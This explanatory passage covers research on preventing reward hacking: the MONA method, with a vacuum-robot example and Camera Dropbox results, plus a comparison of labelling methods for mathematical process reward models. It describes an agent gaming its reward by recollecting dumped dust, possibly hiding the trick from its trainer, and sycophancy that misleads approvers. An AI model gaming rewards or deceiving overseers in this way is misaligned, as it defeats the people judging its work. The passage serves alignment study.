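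The vacuum cleaner illustrates both cases. A trainer who forgot about the kitchen can correct the label for turning left after seeing the 10 grams of dust collected there. But suppose the robot can empty its bin onto the floor and collect the same dust again. A trainer who sees only the total collected would approve, but would probably object if asked to judge the emptying in advance. Showing the trainer the whole trip would also expose the trick, unless the robot could hide it.

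An overseer's foresight doesn't prevent every kind of reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues classify sycophancy as a single-step hack, because one pleasing answer is enough to earn approval. Their method, MONA, can't prevent this and still leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps.

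### The cost of poor foresight

If the overseer correctly estimates the value of acting perfectly after each step, MONA finds the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the overseer doesn't need to know the best policy to be useful. If approval gives the correct future value of an expert's behaviour, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Suppose an expert habitually turns right in the hallway but always cleans the kitchen when they are in it. Immediate reward plus approval still comes to 9 for turning left and 2 for turning right, so the MONA agent turns left, whereas a robot that copied the expert would turn right.

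This proof requires the overseer to know what the left turn would lead to. An overseer who never thinks of the kitchen would approve of neither turn, so the robot would turn right for the immediate 2 grams. MONA deliberately does not use the dust that the robot later collects to correct the overseer.

The same restriction also rules out good surprises. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but that experts later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They propose the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate reliably, and don't recommend it for today's systems, whose hacks developers can usually detect and fix.

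Bad approval can also be worse than none. In Camera Dropbox, an agent without approval had to optimise over more steps before it could do the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than one with very noisy approval.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. One classifier predicted the probability of intended behaviour and another the probability of a hack, and the difference between these probabilities served as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the reference agents, so too little training could explain most of the shortfall. The absence of hacks is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack it. Since one classifier had learned to recognise hacks, the experiment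 didn't test an overseer who can't detect them.

### Correct now or likely to succeed later

In mathematics, researchers can compare judgements of single steps with judgements based on what happens afterwards. A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution. It needs labels for the steps, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three ways of obtaining them:

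- People mark each step as right or wrong.
- A language model acts as the judge and does the same.
- A language model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the label depends on how many attempts reach the known final answer.

The share of successful attempts estimates the step's action value, Q, under the policy of the model that finishes the solution. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with γ = 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a model meant to find errors, because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right step.

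Suppose a model reaches the correct answer 10% of the time after one wrong step and 30% of the time after one right step. Zhang and colleagues normally counted a step as right if any of eight attempts to continue from it reached the correct answer. The wrong step would then pass 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and the right step 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). Requiring at least four successes would reject nearly all such wrong steps, but would accept the right step only 19% of the time. In their experiments, stricter thresholds made the reward model worse.

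The researchers tested how well each reward model found the first error in a solution, or recognised that there was none. The F1 score is high only if the model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. They also used each model to choose the best of eight solutions and checked only its final answer.

| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Right answer when choosing from eight |
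|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best overall for finding errors, despite the smaller data set. But they came from different solutions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole difference. The AI judge and the repeated attempts used the same solutions, so those two methods can be compared more fairly. Repeated attempts had a higher F1 than human labels on GSM8K, a set of easier problems (74.0 against 68.2), but a much lower one on Omni-MATH, the hardest set (19.8 against 44.3).

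The ranking reversed when only the final answer counted, although the differences were small. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. A label based on later success can help choose an answer without identifying faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this on solutions that contained an error but still reached the right answer. A model trained on the public Math-Shepherd data, which also used repeated attempts, found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

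The right way to combine the steps' scores also depends on what the labels mean. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. If each score already estimates the chance of eventual success, multiplying them counts the same future several times, as does a robot that adds up far-sighted ratings. The last step's score alone worked better than the product for models trained on labels from repeated attempts, but the product worked better for models trained on labels from humans or AI judges.

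These results favour human labels over outcomes for a task where people judge whether a step is valid. They don't show that people are better at predicting a step's consequences. An algebra error is wrong even if someone later repairs it, but turning left in the hallway is good only if it leads to the kitchen.

Researchers can also use each kind of label to check the other. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the AI judge and the repeated attempts agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, yet a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the labels from repeated attempts. Their final model of the same size, trained on data filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5 and found 53.9% of the errors in solutions with correct final answers.
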